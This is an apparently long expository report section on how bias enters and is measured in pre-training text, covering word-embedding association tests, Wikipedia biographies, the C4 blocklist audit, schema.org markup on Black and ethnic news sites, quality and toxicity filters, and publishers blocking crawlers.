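A word embedding represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A program computes the vectors from which words appear near each other in a large collection of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Since the vectors come only from the text, researchers use them to study the associations in that text.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found gender bias in a popular set of word vectors trained on Google News articles. The same arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They note that one might have hoped for little gender bias in these vectors, because many of the articles' writers were professional journalists.

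The researchers then had a program generate 150 pairs of words that differed in roughly the same way as "she" and "he", and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each pair. At least half of the workers rated 29 of the pairs as gender stereotypes, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", and 72 as appropriate, such as "queen" and "king". The program looked for the most strongly gendered pairs, so 29 in 150 does not measure how common stereotypes are in news text.

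In a second test, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the news vectors with vectors trained on a general web crawl. They ranked occupations from most female to most male in each set, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. Journalists and people writing on the web therefore seem to associate much the same jobs with women. But the correlation only measures the order of the jobs, so the associations could still have been weaker in the news. The two sets of vectors also came from different algorithms.

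These stereotypes can survive editing because editors check one article at a time and have no reason to object to an accurate report that mentions a female nurse.

Simple counts can even suggest the opposite of the actual association. "Male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse" because writers tend to mention what readers would not assume. Word vectors partly avoid this problem because they compare all the contexts in which words appear, and they place "nurse" closer to words for women.

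Less polished writing is not necessarily more biased by such measures. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) compares vectors across seven languages and three types of text, and reports that tweets may be less biased than "redacted" text, which apparently means edited text. If so, a filter that replaced tweets with articles could reduce insults but strengthen stereotypes.

### Biographies on Wikipedia

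Wikipedia's editors are mostly volunteers, but they check and correct each other's work, and many quality filters use Wikipedia as an example of good text. But it covers far more men than women. *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (Yunus, Chen and Demartini, 2025) found that around 17% of articles in the English edition, presumably meaning biographies, were about women, and that this share had grown steadily for 20 years.

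Some of this gap exists because men historically held most of the prominent positions. But *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, reports that women and people of colour are less likely to have an article than similarly notable white men.

The gender gap varies by language within a single curated project. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) examined the people listed in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. Among those recorded as speaking or writing German, 18.1% were women, compared with 29.7% for English and 47.2% for Czech.

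It is harder to tell whether articles describe groups differently, because the people in them also differ in other ways. For example, the words most typical of men's biographies on Wikipedia include "season", "League" and "club", because Wikipedia has many articles about male athletes. Those words are little evidence of how an editor would describe a man and a woman with the same career.

Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, therefore matched each biography with one of a similar person from a comparison group. They started with 444,045 English articles about living people and matched them by the categories editors had assigned. Sharing a rare category, such as "American short story writers", counted for more than sharing a common one, such as "Living people". They discarded pairs with fewer than two categories in common.

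Matching changed the results. The table shows the average length, in words, of articles about three groups of Americans and of comparison articles, which were mostly about white Americans.

| Group | All articles: group | All articles: comparison | Matched pairs: group | Matched pairs: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 902 | 711 | 943 | 959 |
| Asian American | 738 | 711 | 792 | 854 |
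| Hispanic/Latinx American | 973 | 711 | 1,017 | 1,027 |

Without matching, articles about all three groups seem longer. With matching, articles about Asian Americans are shorter than those about comparable people, and the other two differences are not statistically significant. A comparison of pages with and without schema.org markup could mislead in the same way if it ignored who and what the pages were about.

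Articles about women were 16% shorter than those about matched men and were available in fewer languages (5.4 on average, compared with 6.1). They were also newer and had fewer edits, which may explain part of the difference. For transgender women, the "Personal Life" section took up 7.3% of the article, compared with 1.9% for matched men, and often focused on gender identity. An article can give this subject that much space without using impolite language, so it would contain nothing that a toxicity filter is designed to remove.

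Field and colleagues can't always tell whether such differences come from Wikipedia's editors, the sources they cite or society. Comparing language editions helps because the people are the same in each. Among 912 matched pairs with articles in Spanish, the articles about African Americans averaged 660 words, while those about their matches averaged 824. In English, the same African Americans had slightly longer articles than their matches, though not significantly, so differences in their careers can't explain the gap in Spanish.

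A text can also contain a stereotype without endorsing it. *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (2025) points out that Wikipedia documents where some well-known stereotypes came from, while news articles and social media can spread them. A program that counts which words occur together may treat both kinds of text alike.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

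Huber and colleagues left word-association tests of their CCQA data to future work. The best known of these tests is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. They modelled it on a psychological test that uses how quickly people sort words to measure their associations. To apply WEAT to filtered text, a researcher would train word vectors on that text and then measure how close the vectors for certain words are to each other.

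The test needs four lists of words. Two "target" lists, *X* and *Y*, could contain stereotypically male and female jobs. Two "attribute" lists, *A* and *B*, could contain male and female pronouns. Closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The association score of a word *w* is its average closeness to one attribute list minus its average closeness to the other:

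*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over all *a* in *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over all *b* in *B*.

In this invented example, *A* contains "he" and "him", and *B* contains "she" and "her". If "carpenter" has cosines of 0.47 and 0.43 with the male pronouns and 0.27 and 0.23 with the female ones, its score is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20.

| Word | List | Mean cosine with *A* | Mean cosine with *B* | Association score |
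|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpenter | *X* | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| engineer | *X* | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| nurse | *Y* | 0.26 | 0.42 | −0.16 |
| librarian | *Y* | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The effect size, *d*, compares the average scores of the two target lists and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how spread out they are:

*d* = (mean score in *X* − mean score in *Y*) / standard deviation of the scores in *X* and *Y* together.

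The averages here are 0.12 and −0.08, and the standard deviation is 0.128, so *d* = 0.20 / 0.128 = 1.56. With the standard deviation calculated this way, the largest possible value is 2. A positive *d* means the jobs in *X* are closer to the male pronouns than the jobs in *Y* are, and 0 means no average difference.

Dividing by the standard deviation can hide a filter's effect. If filtering halved all four association scores, the difference between the lists would fall from 0.20 to 0.10, but the standard deviation would also halve, and *d* would stay at 1.56. A researcher testing a filter should therefore also report the difference before the division.

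A large effect size can also result by chance from how the vectors are distributed, as *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains, so researchers add a permutation test. They split the target words into two equal lists in every possible way, or in a large random sample of ways, and check how often the difference is as large as the original. Four words allow only six groupings, so although the original grouping gives the largest difference, a random choice would pick it one time in six. With eight words in each list, there are 12,870 groupings, which makes chance much easier to rule out.

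### Testing sentences instead of words

Many newer models give a word a different vector in each sentence, so they have no single vector for "nurse". May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, adapted WEAT to such models. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, puts each word into simple templates to make sentences such as "This is Katie." and "Jamel is here." A model converts each sentence into one vector, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in WEAT. The templates add as little meaning as possible so that the result depends mainly on the inserted word.

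SEAT can also test ideas that no single word expresses. One version used the sentence "[name] is an engineer with superior technical skills" to test whether a model associates successful women with being unlikable.

On a test of how strongly male and female names are associated with words for career and family, vectors trained on a web crawl had an effect size of 1.74, while BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and books, had 0.08. The two models also work very differently, so their training text might not explain the gap. May and colleagues also warn that the test can detect bias but cannot show that there is none.

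BERT's results were also inconsistent. One test paired men with maths and women with the arts, and another replaced maths with science. The two stereotypes are nearly the same, but the probability of getting such a result by chance was about 0.00001 for one test and 0.14 for the other. May and colleagues suspect that the words on a list do not form a single concept for the model, or that cosine is a poor measure of similarity between sentences.

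### Do the scores predict what applications do?

In the best-known criticism, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether a system built on vectors with a lower WEAT score treats people more equally. They trained vectors, made them more or less biased by changing the training text or the vectors themselves, and built applications on each version. One application worked out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may wrongly connect "she" with the nurse. Other applications detected hate speech in English or Spanish.

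Across hundreds of models, the researchers found no consistent relationship between WEAT scores and bias in the applications. The correlation was moderately positive in a few settings but absent or negative in most. They had counted 34 papers using WEAT or SEAT at a few conferences since January 2020, which means many researchers were relying on a link that nobody had confirmed.

The choice of words causes further problems. An existing Spanish version of the test kept the name "Amy", which is uncommon in Spanish and sounds upper-class. Its words for both science and art were nearly all grammatically feminine, and words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors whatever they mean. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to replace many of the words.

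Short word lists also leave a lot of uncertainty in bias estimates. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) found that the usual lists often don't provide strong evidence of systematic bias, even when a single score suggests it. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

Katô and Miyao (2024) argue in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the earlier study had often compared two different biases. For example, its WEAT lists concerned school subjects and family life, while the pronoun test concerned jobs. They repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors, using lists taken from the application's own test data. For the pronoun task, the correlations rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the old lists to between 0.83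 and 0.91 with the new ones.

This is good evidence that the choice of words matters, but not that WEAT is a general predictor. Katô and Miyao had also used expanded versions of the new lists to make the vectors more or less biased, which may have strengthened the relationship. For hate speech detectors, the correlations stayed small even with matched lists. One possible reason is that a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, while WEAT is based only on the words. In the pronoun task, even vectors with a WEAT score of 0 produced an accuracy gap of about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

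Results for language models are similarly mixed. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in a task based on biographies, though the comparison included only five models. Another association measure had correlated strongly with bias in applications, but *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that the correlation disappeared when researchers calculated the measure on a different dataset. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) concludes from earlier research that association tests can give conflicting results, and that a score can change while a model's behaviour stays the same.

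These criticisms matter less for the claim that marked-up pages are less biased, because that claim is about human writing, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT a good way to describe bias in human writing. The criticisms matter more when a developer uses the WEAT score to predict how a model will behave.

Research on OLMo, a family of models with public training data, shows that a model's gender bias can follow its training data or shift in the opposite direction. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that an early version, before any instruction training, closely followed the proportions of men and women associated with each occupation in its pre-training data. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied the later OLMo 3 in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. Most of the 15 occupations they examined appeared mainly with men in its instruction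 data, but training on those data more than doubled the odds that the model would make a worker in a story female when the prompt gave no gender.

### What a low score would show about a filtered collection

If vectors trained on marked-up pages had a clearly lower WEAT score for gender and jobs than vectors trained on a matched set of unmarked pages, that would be useful evidence that the marked-up text associates those jobs less consistently with one gender. No one has shown such a difference for CCQA.

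A low score for gender bias would not show that the text treats other groups fairly. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who doesn't think of testing for caste, and so never notices a bias against certain Indian surnames. A low gender score also would not show whether the text contains hate speech. A collection full of racist rants could score 0 for gender bias about jobs if the rants never mentioned men, women or jobs.

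The score could also be low because the text rarely uses the listed words. Hotel FAQs rarely mention carpenters or librarians, and a program can't place a word's vector accurately from only a few examples. These errors may hide an association or create one. The researcher should therefore check how often each word appears, compare equal amounts of text on similar subjects, and train the vectors several times to see how much the score varies by chance.

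Developers should choose word lists based on the harm they are worried about. For a travel assistant, they might pair nationalities with words for honesty and crime. If the two collections score differently, people should read some of the passages behind the scores, because a page that warns travellers against a prejudice can use the same words as a page that repeats it.

### The 2021 audit of C4

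Dodge and colleagues started with a biased model and looked for a possible source of the bias in its training data. They tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering system based on T5, which was trained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions, each comparing people from two of 15 ethnic groups and providing no evidence for either answer. One question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman who attended the same classes, and asked which of them drove badly.

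The researchers measured how often the model associated each group with something good, either by choosing it for a favourable description or by choosing the other group for an unfavourable one. The figure was 67.1% for "Jewish", the highest of the 15 groups, and 37.0% for "Arab", the second lowest after "African" (36.6%). They examined "Jewish" and "Arab" more closely because the results were extreme and both words were easy to search for.

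This led to a count of positive and negative words in C4. The share of positive words was 7.5 percentage points higher near "Jewish" than near "Arab". The size of the gap depends heavily on the word list. It was 2.0 points with another standard list and 1.4 with a short list based on the questions. The share was higher near "Jewish" with all three lists, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

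The gap in C4 is in the same direction as the model's bias, but Dodge and colleagues stress that they did not show that the gap caused the bias. To show that, someone would have to change the associations in the training data, train a new model and ask it the same questions.

They then repeated the count for two news sites that are among the largest sources in C4.

| Text | Positive near "Jewish" | Positive near "Arab" | Gap |
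|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 73.2% | 65.7% | 7.5 points |
| *New York Times* | 74.0% | 69.5% | 4.5 points |
| Al Jazeera | 42.5% | 42.8% | −0.3 points |

Both sites have smaller gaps than C4 as a whole, which somewhat supports the idea that professional editing reduces bias. But the samples are small. Al Jazeera had only about 1,600 sentiment words near "Jewish", so chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 3 points in either direction, even if every word were an independent observation.

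The two sites also have smaller gaps for very different reasons. In Al Jazeera's text, the words near "Jewish" and "Arab" are mostly negative, perhaps because it reports so much on war, so the two groups score alike on this measure. A developer who chose Al Jazeera to close the gap would also make the text around both words far more negative. Both newsrooms employ professional editors, so professional editing is a poor guide to which of these patterns a text will follow.

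Dodge and colleagues also examined what C4's blocklist had removed. The list, originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, had cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million. The researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary. Groups that were mostly sexual accounted for only 31% of these documents, and other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

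Of the identity terms the researchers tested, those for sexual orientation had the strongest link with removal. They read a sample of 50 documents and judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of the removed documents discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. The blocklist may have correctly removed most of the sample, but it also removed some ordinary writing about gay people.

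The blocklist also removed writing *by* minorities at higher rates. The researchers could not identify the writers, so they estimated each document's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. One reason may be that some groups have reclaimed slurs, and a blocklist removes documents containing those words regardless of who uses them or how.

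After filtering, only 0.07% of C4's documents were in African American English. If the blocklist removed 42% of them, their share before that step was only about 0.11%. The blocklist therefore worsened a shortage that mostly existed already. The dialect program may also exaggerate the shortage, because it was trained on tweets and people usually write web pages more formally. Even so, Dodge and colleagues advise against blocklists, partly because text can be hateful without containing a listed word.

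### Why choosing sources can't remove every bias

Since the two news sites had different gaps, Dodge and colleagues suggest that a developer might reduce a particular bias by choosing sources carefully, but that controlling many biases at once this way seems very challenging. The first difficulty is the number of biases. Their 15 ethnic groups alone form 105 pairs, and a developer would also have to consider gender, religion, disability and age, each in relation to traits such as honesty, intelligence and violence.

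A source that reduces one of these biases may make another worse. Suppose one newspaper is 6 points more positive about Jews than about Arabs, and 2 points more positive about men than about women. Another is 6 points more positive about Arabs than about Jews, and 8 points more positive about men than about women. If both mention all four groups equally often, an equal mixture closes the ethnic gap but leaves a gender gap of 5 points, larger than the first newspaper's. No mixture of the two can close the gender gap, because both favour men. The similar job rankings in Google News and the web crawl suggest that this problem occurs with gender stereotypes in real text.

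Mixing sources can also create a much larger gap between groups than either source has alone. Suppose a collection gets 80% of its sentiment words near "Jewish" from the *New York Times* and 20% from Al Jazeera, and the shares are reversed for "Arab". With the percentages in the table above, 67.7% of the words near "Jewish" would be positive, compared with 48.1% near "Arab". The gap would be almost 20 points, although it is less than 5 in either source. A developer would therefore have to control how often each source mentions each group, as well as how it describes that group.

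Every added requirement also excludes some text, and pre-training needs a great deal of text. A developer who chooses sources by name can at least measure the gaps in coverage and adjust the mixture. A schema.org filter accepts any site with the right labels, so the mixture depends on which sites use them.

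## Whose writing do these filters leave out?

A filter can lower the rate of hate speech and still add bias if it drops some groups' writing more often than others'. In 2021, Black and ethnic news organisations in the United States used schema.org markup much less than large national ones, so a filter that required it would have dropped a larger share of the Black and ethnic outlets. Quality filters and word lists also affect groups unevenly, although some of the most striking figures apply to fewer cases than they seem to.

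### Markup on Black, ethnic and local news sites

In *The Invisible Infrastructures of Online Visibility*, Ivancsics, Washington and colleagues (2023) examined how easily search engines and social media can interpret articles from American news organisations. In June 2021 they took three front-page stories from each of 742 organisations, 2,226 in all, and recorded the schema.org, Facebook and Twitter labels in each page's code.

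An organisation counted as having schema.org markup if at least one of its stories contained a JSON-LD block. The researchers called the markup weak if it gave little more than the type of item and its web address. In the table, "fuller" markup is anything beyond that.

| News organisations | Number | Any schema.org markup | Fuller markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 96% | 80% |
| Online-only | 37 | 100% | 89% |
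| Local | 326 | 90% | 57% |
| Black | 184 | 58% | 11% |
| Ethnic and diaspora | 145 | 58% | 27% |

The last column shows organisations with any markup, minus those with weak markup. The paper's text gives higher figures for large organisations (84%) and local ones (67%) because it wrongly counts organisations with no markup as having fuller markup.

Ivancsics and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to publishing software. About 64% of the Black organisations and 52% of the ethnic ones used ordinary WordPress, where the typical news page was labelled as using schema.org but had no properties filled in. Local papers owned by the Gannett chain used its in-house system, which typically filled in 17 properties, including the author, headline and date. Price was only part of the reason, since BLOX, which costs upwards of $1,500 a month, filled in three properties, while the much cheaper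 Wix filled in 10.

A markup filter would therefore have treated a Black newspaper and a Gannett newspaper differently even if their editors were equally careful. Black organisations made up 25% of the sample, but would have made up 19% of the outlets that passed a filter for any schema.org markup and 6% of those that passed a filter for fuller markup. Under the same two filters, the share of ethnic and diaspora outlets would have fallen from 20% to 15% and 12% respectively, while the share of local outlets would have risen from 44% to 51% and 58%.

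The researchers assembled the sample to cover several kinds of outlet, so these shares don't describe the American press as a whole. The figures are more than five years old, and markup has spread since. The study searched only for JSON-LD, so it may have missed outlets that used Microdata, the format in CCQA's published procedure. That procedure would have dropped nearly all of these stories anyway, whoever published them, because news stories are rarely lists of questions and answers.

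A filter that accepted Facebook's Open Graph tags would still have favoured large outlets, but much less. The tags appeared on 79% of the Black outlets and 78% of the ethnic ones, compared with at least 98% in the other three categories. They would also have been a weaker sign of effort, because so many sites have them.

A filter that dropped Black newspapers would leave national newspapers' coverage of Black Americans, but it would remove more of the reporting in which Black journalists decide what counts as news about their own communities. Nobody has measured whether this would make the remaining text more prejudiced, but it would make Black Americans' accounts of themselves rarer, even if every remaining article were polite.

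### Whose pages quality filters drop

Much of the evidence on quality filters comes from two older studies. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on them, although some developers now rate pages with a language model instead of the classifiers these studies tested.

For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers were useful because they are all the same kind of publication, and researchers can infer something about the families a school serves from its location.

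The researchers then compared the 968 schools for which they had enough data. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas had higher average scores, but each effect was small. Where local home values were twice as high, for instance, the average score was one percentage point higher. The score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is of high quality.

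Small effects can add up, however. One hypothetical school has 2,000 pupils and is in a wholly urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another has 500 pupils and is in a county that is 70% rural, where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The study's estimates imply a gap of about 11 points between them. Even so, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

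Topic had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. The comparison of schools did not control for topic, so pupils at richer schools may have scored higher partly because they wrote about different topics.

Gururangan and colleagues also used the classifier to score about 17,600 professional news articles and found no significant difference between reliable and unreliable sources. The result shows no gain in accuracy that might have led a developer to accept the differences described above.

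In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with a page describing their creator, and used software to extract the creator's interests, occupation and location. They then ran another page from each site through ten filters, some meant to find good writing and others to find English.

For most filters, the researchers simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. A filter unaffected by occupation would have removed about 10% of each occupation's pages. A classifier like GPT-3's removed 33% of pages on home inspectors' sites and 24% of those on estate agents' sites. One trained on Wikipedia alone removed about 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma". When the researchers instead kept only the top 10%, the Wikipedia classifier retained 33% of sopranos' pages and 35% of pages by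 people who described themselves as laureates.

These preferences largely reflect the text each classifier was trained to favour, since Wikipedia contains more about opera than about damp basements. Less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak.

Language filters had a clearer regional pattern. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a looser test for English. Some of the removed pages had a translation alongside the English text, and others had names of people or products that the software mistook for another language. The researchers found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

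The simple rules that DeepMind used for Gopher removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Most of the other filters also favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages on the same topic. The researchers had expected organisations to do better, because they can pay for editing. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

A markup filter could easily have the opposite effect, since businesses have more reason than hobbyists to add labels. A developer who used both kinds of filter could lose a hobbyist's pages to the markup filter and a small shop's pages to the other.

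*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared how 16 filters scored web texts in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave lower scores to the texts in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as a model of good writing.

The result is less certain than the count suggests, because a program identified the dialect of each text. When three native speakers checked the program's work on C4, they found recognisable features of African American Language in only 23% of the texts it had labelled with the highest confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. If the texts in the filter comparison had the same problem, some filters may have rejected lists that few developers would want to keep.

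### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In their comparison of seven filters, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that removal rates differed by gender and origin. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) later covered a wider set of identities and examined guardrails as well as filters. Guardrails are models that check what people type into a chatbot and what it answers.

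They started with 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl and searched the sentences for words and names that indicated a gender or a place of origin. They tested four filters: C4's blocklist, the Hatebase list, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. The three guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and a research model called MD-Judge.

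The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people, cisgender people (those who are not transgender), women and men.

| System | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |
| Hatebase list | 3.5% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 20.5% | 23.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
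| Llama Guard | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. Its figures support this for the three guardrails and C4's blocklist, but the other filters did not flag sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people.

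Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The blocklist therefore caught 76.8% of the flagged sentences about transgender people, but it would not necessarily remove three-quarters of all sentences about them.

The audit's rate could even be higher for a group whose sentences the blocklist removes less often overall. Suppose a collection has 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 10,000 about cisgender people, and at least one filter flags 500 of the sentences about transgender people and 1,000 of those about cisgender people. At the audit's rates, the blocklist would flag 384 sentences about transgender people and 485 about cisgender people, or 3.8% and 4.9% of all the sentences about each group. The true difference could also be larger than the table suggests. To find out, a researcher would need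 to count all the sentences about each group, including those that no filter flagged.

C4's blocklist consists mainly of sexual words, and pornography often uses terms for transgender people, which may account for part of the gap. A similar effect could explain the audit's most extreme result, in which the blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central American origins and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%. Rates this high could come from a few pages that repeat the same phrases. The paper's margins of error would not reflect this repetition because they treat each sentence as independent.

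The researchers also had two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. For example, automated systems flagged a sentence describing a drag queen character as a stand-in for the late activist Sylvia Rivera, but the students would have kept it.

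The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are probably harder than average, so the 88.5% doesn't estimate how often filters are wrong in general. The two students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but since they would have kept most of them, much of this agreement could be chance. Their agreement was 0.46 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

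The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information, such as how doctors examine a wart. They also kept sentences because they expressed a political view or represented a group. They sometimes saw a reason to remove advertisements for sex work, because the text treated women as goods, and sometimes a reason to keep them, because sex workers would otherwise disappear from the record. They cited hate speech or discrimination as a reason for removal in 14 cases and first-person testimony as a reason to keep a sentence in 16. These two reasons can conflict, since someone who describes being the target of a slur may have to quote it.

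The filters also left some apparent hate speech in place. MD-Judge flagged problems of representation or toxicity in 2,948 sentences that had passed all four filters. Some of these may be false alarms, since the students disagreed with most of the guardrails' classifications, but a developer can't assume that a filter that removes harmless text also removes all the hate speech.

### When established publishers block crawlers

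Writing can also be left out before any filter runs. Site owners can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which pages crawlers may or may not fetch. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl's crawler follows it. Since OpenAI announced its own crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, many publishers have used robots.txt to refuse access to AI companies and Common Crawl.

In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that about one in ten of the million most popular websites blocked GPTBot. They also checked 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. Among these, 55.4% of outlets with high ratings for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low ratings. Politically neutral outlets also blocked it more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%).

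In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found the same pattern for Common Crawl's crawler. Between 40% and 50% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked it, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites. If a country had equal numbers of the two, and 45% of the reputable sites and 5% of the misinformation sites blocked the crawler, reputable sites would make up 37% of those it could still visit.

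Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's text from 2020 and 2025. The share from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences, on the left or the right, rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. The paper's discussion section reports much larger increases for partisan text, comparing the periods before and after 2023, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. The researchers do not claim that blocking caused these changes. The educational quality of FineWeb's text rose slightly by the score they used.

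Common Crawl's separate news archive shows a related change. *Infini-News* (2026), which describes a dataset built from that archive, reports that the monthly number of articles fell from about mid-2023 onward, when many publishers began to block the crawler. It warns that the later articles may come disproportionately from outlets that did not block it.

Publishers are still adding restrictions. In June 2026, American publishers told Common Crawl to stop collecting their articles and delete those in its archive (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). In November, the *Wall Street Journal* began to refuse bots by default (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about 75% of top news publishers had blocked AI crawlers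 since mid-2023, but that some lifted their blocks in 2024. Publishers that blocked crawlers had lost about 7% of their traffic within six weeks.

This matters for a markup filter because large news organisations, which had some of the fullest markup in 2021, are also among the publishers most likely to refuse crawlers. A filter can keep only what the crawler collected, so the same rule applied to a 2026 crawl may find fewer of the professional publishers it was meant to find. This problem largely doesn't affect CCQA, whose pages date from 2020 and 2021.

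Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers use blocking rates to adjust how much they take from each kind of source. That could restore the balance between moderate and partisan news, but the moderate news would then come from fewer outlets.

These publishers usually chose to be left out, unlike the writers whose pages a quality filter discards. Lucy and colleagues point out that exclusion is not always a harm, since some people do not want their work in training data. But a robots.txt file may not reflect the site owner's decision, because software can generate it, as it can schema.org markup. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that content-management systems or search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of these files.

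### When is the loss worth it?

A developer could reasonably reply that every filter discards some harmless writing, and that the loss is acceptable if hate speech falls enough. The groups whose writing is discarded are often the targets of hate speech, so they also stand to gain from its removal.

More text associated with a group is not always better for it, either. Deas and colleagues found that C4's blocklist, which removes African American English at a high rate, also removed many texts that their annotators considered inappropriate or stereotyping. Restoring everything the blocklist removed would therefore restore some caricatures. Of the texts with features of the dialect that survived the blocklist, the annotators thought 51% were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some came from corporate social media accounts that imitated the dialect to sell things. However, the annotators agreed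 on what counts as a stereotype no more often than chance would predict.

The answer depends on how much hate speech a filter removes and how much other text about the same group it removes too. In an invented example, a collection of a million pages has 10,000 written by Tavians and 2,000 that are hateful towards them. The markup filter keeps 20% of the Tavians' pages, 40% of the hateful pages and 50% of all other pages. The toxicity filter keeps 90% of the Tavians' pages, 20% of the hateful pages and 95% of all other pages.

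| | Before filtering | After the markup filter | After the toxicity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 1,000,000 | 496,800 | 948,000 |
| Hateful pages | 2,000 (0.20%) | 800 (0.16%) | 400 (0.04%) |
| Pages by Tavians | 10,000 (1.0%) | 2,000 (0.4%) | 9,000 (0.9%) |
| Pages by Tavians per hateful page | 5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |

The markup filter lowers the prevalence of hate speech, but it also halves the number of pages by Tavians in the training data for each page that attacks them. In general, if a filter keeps a share *g* of a group's own pages and a share *h* of the pages that attack it, the ratio of the first to the second changes by a factor of *g*/*h*. The ratio improves only if *g* is greater than *h*.

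To judge a real filter, a researcher would have to count both kinds of page before and after filtering, for each group that might be affected. Writing by a group and writing about it need separate counts, because a filter can remove one and leave the other. The counts must also include text that no filter flags, which the 2026 audit's rates for each group leave out. People would also have to read some of the removed pages, because the pages mentioning transgender people, for example, could be mostly pornography or mostly advice and memoir.

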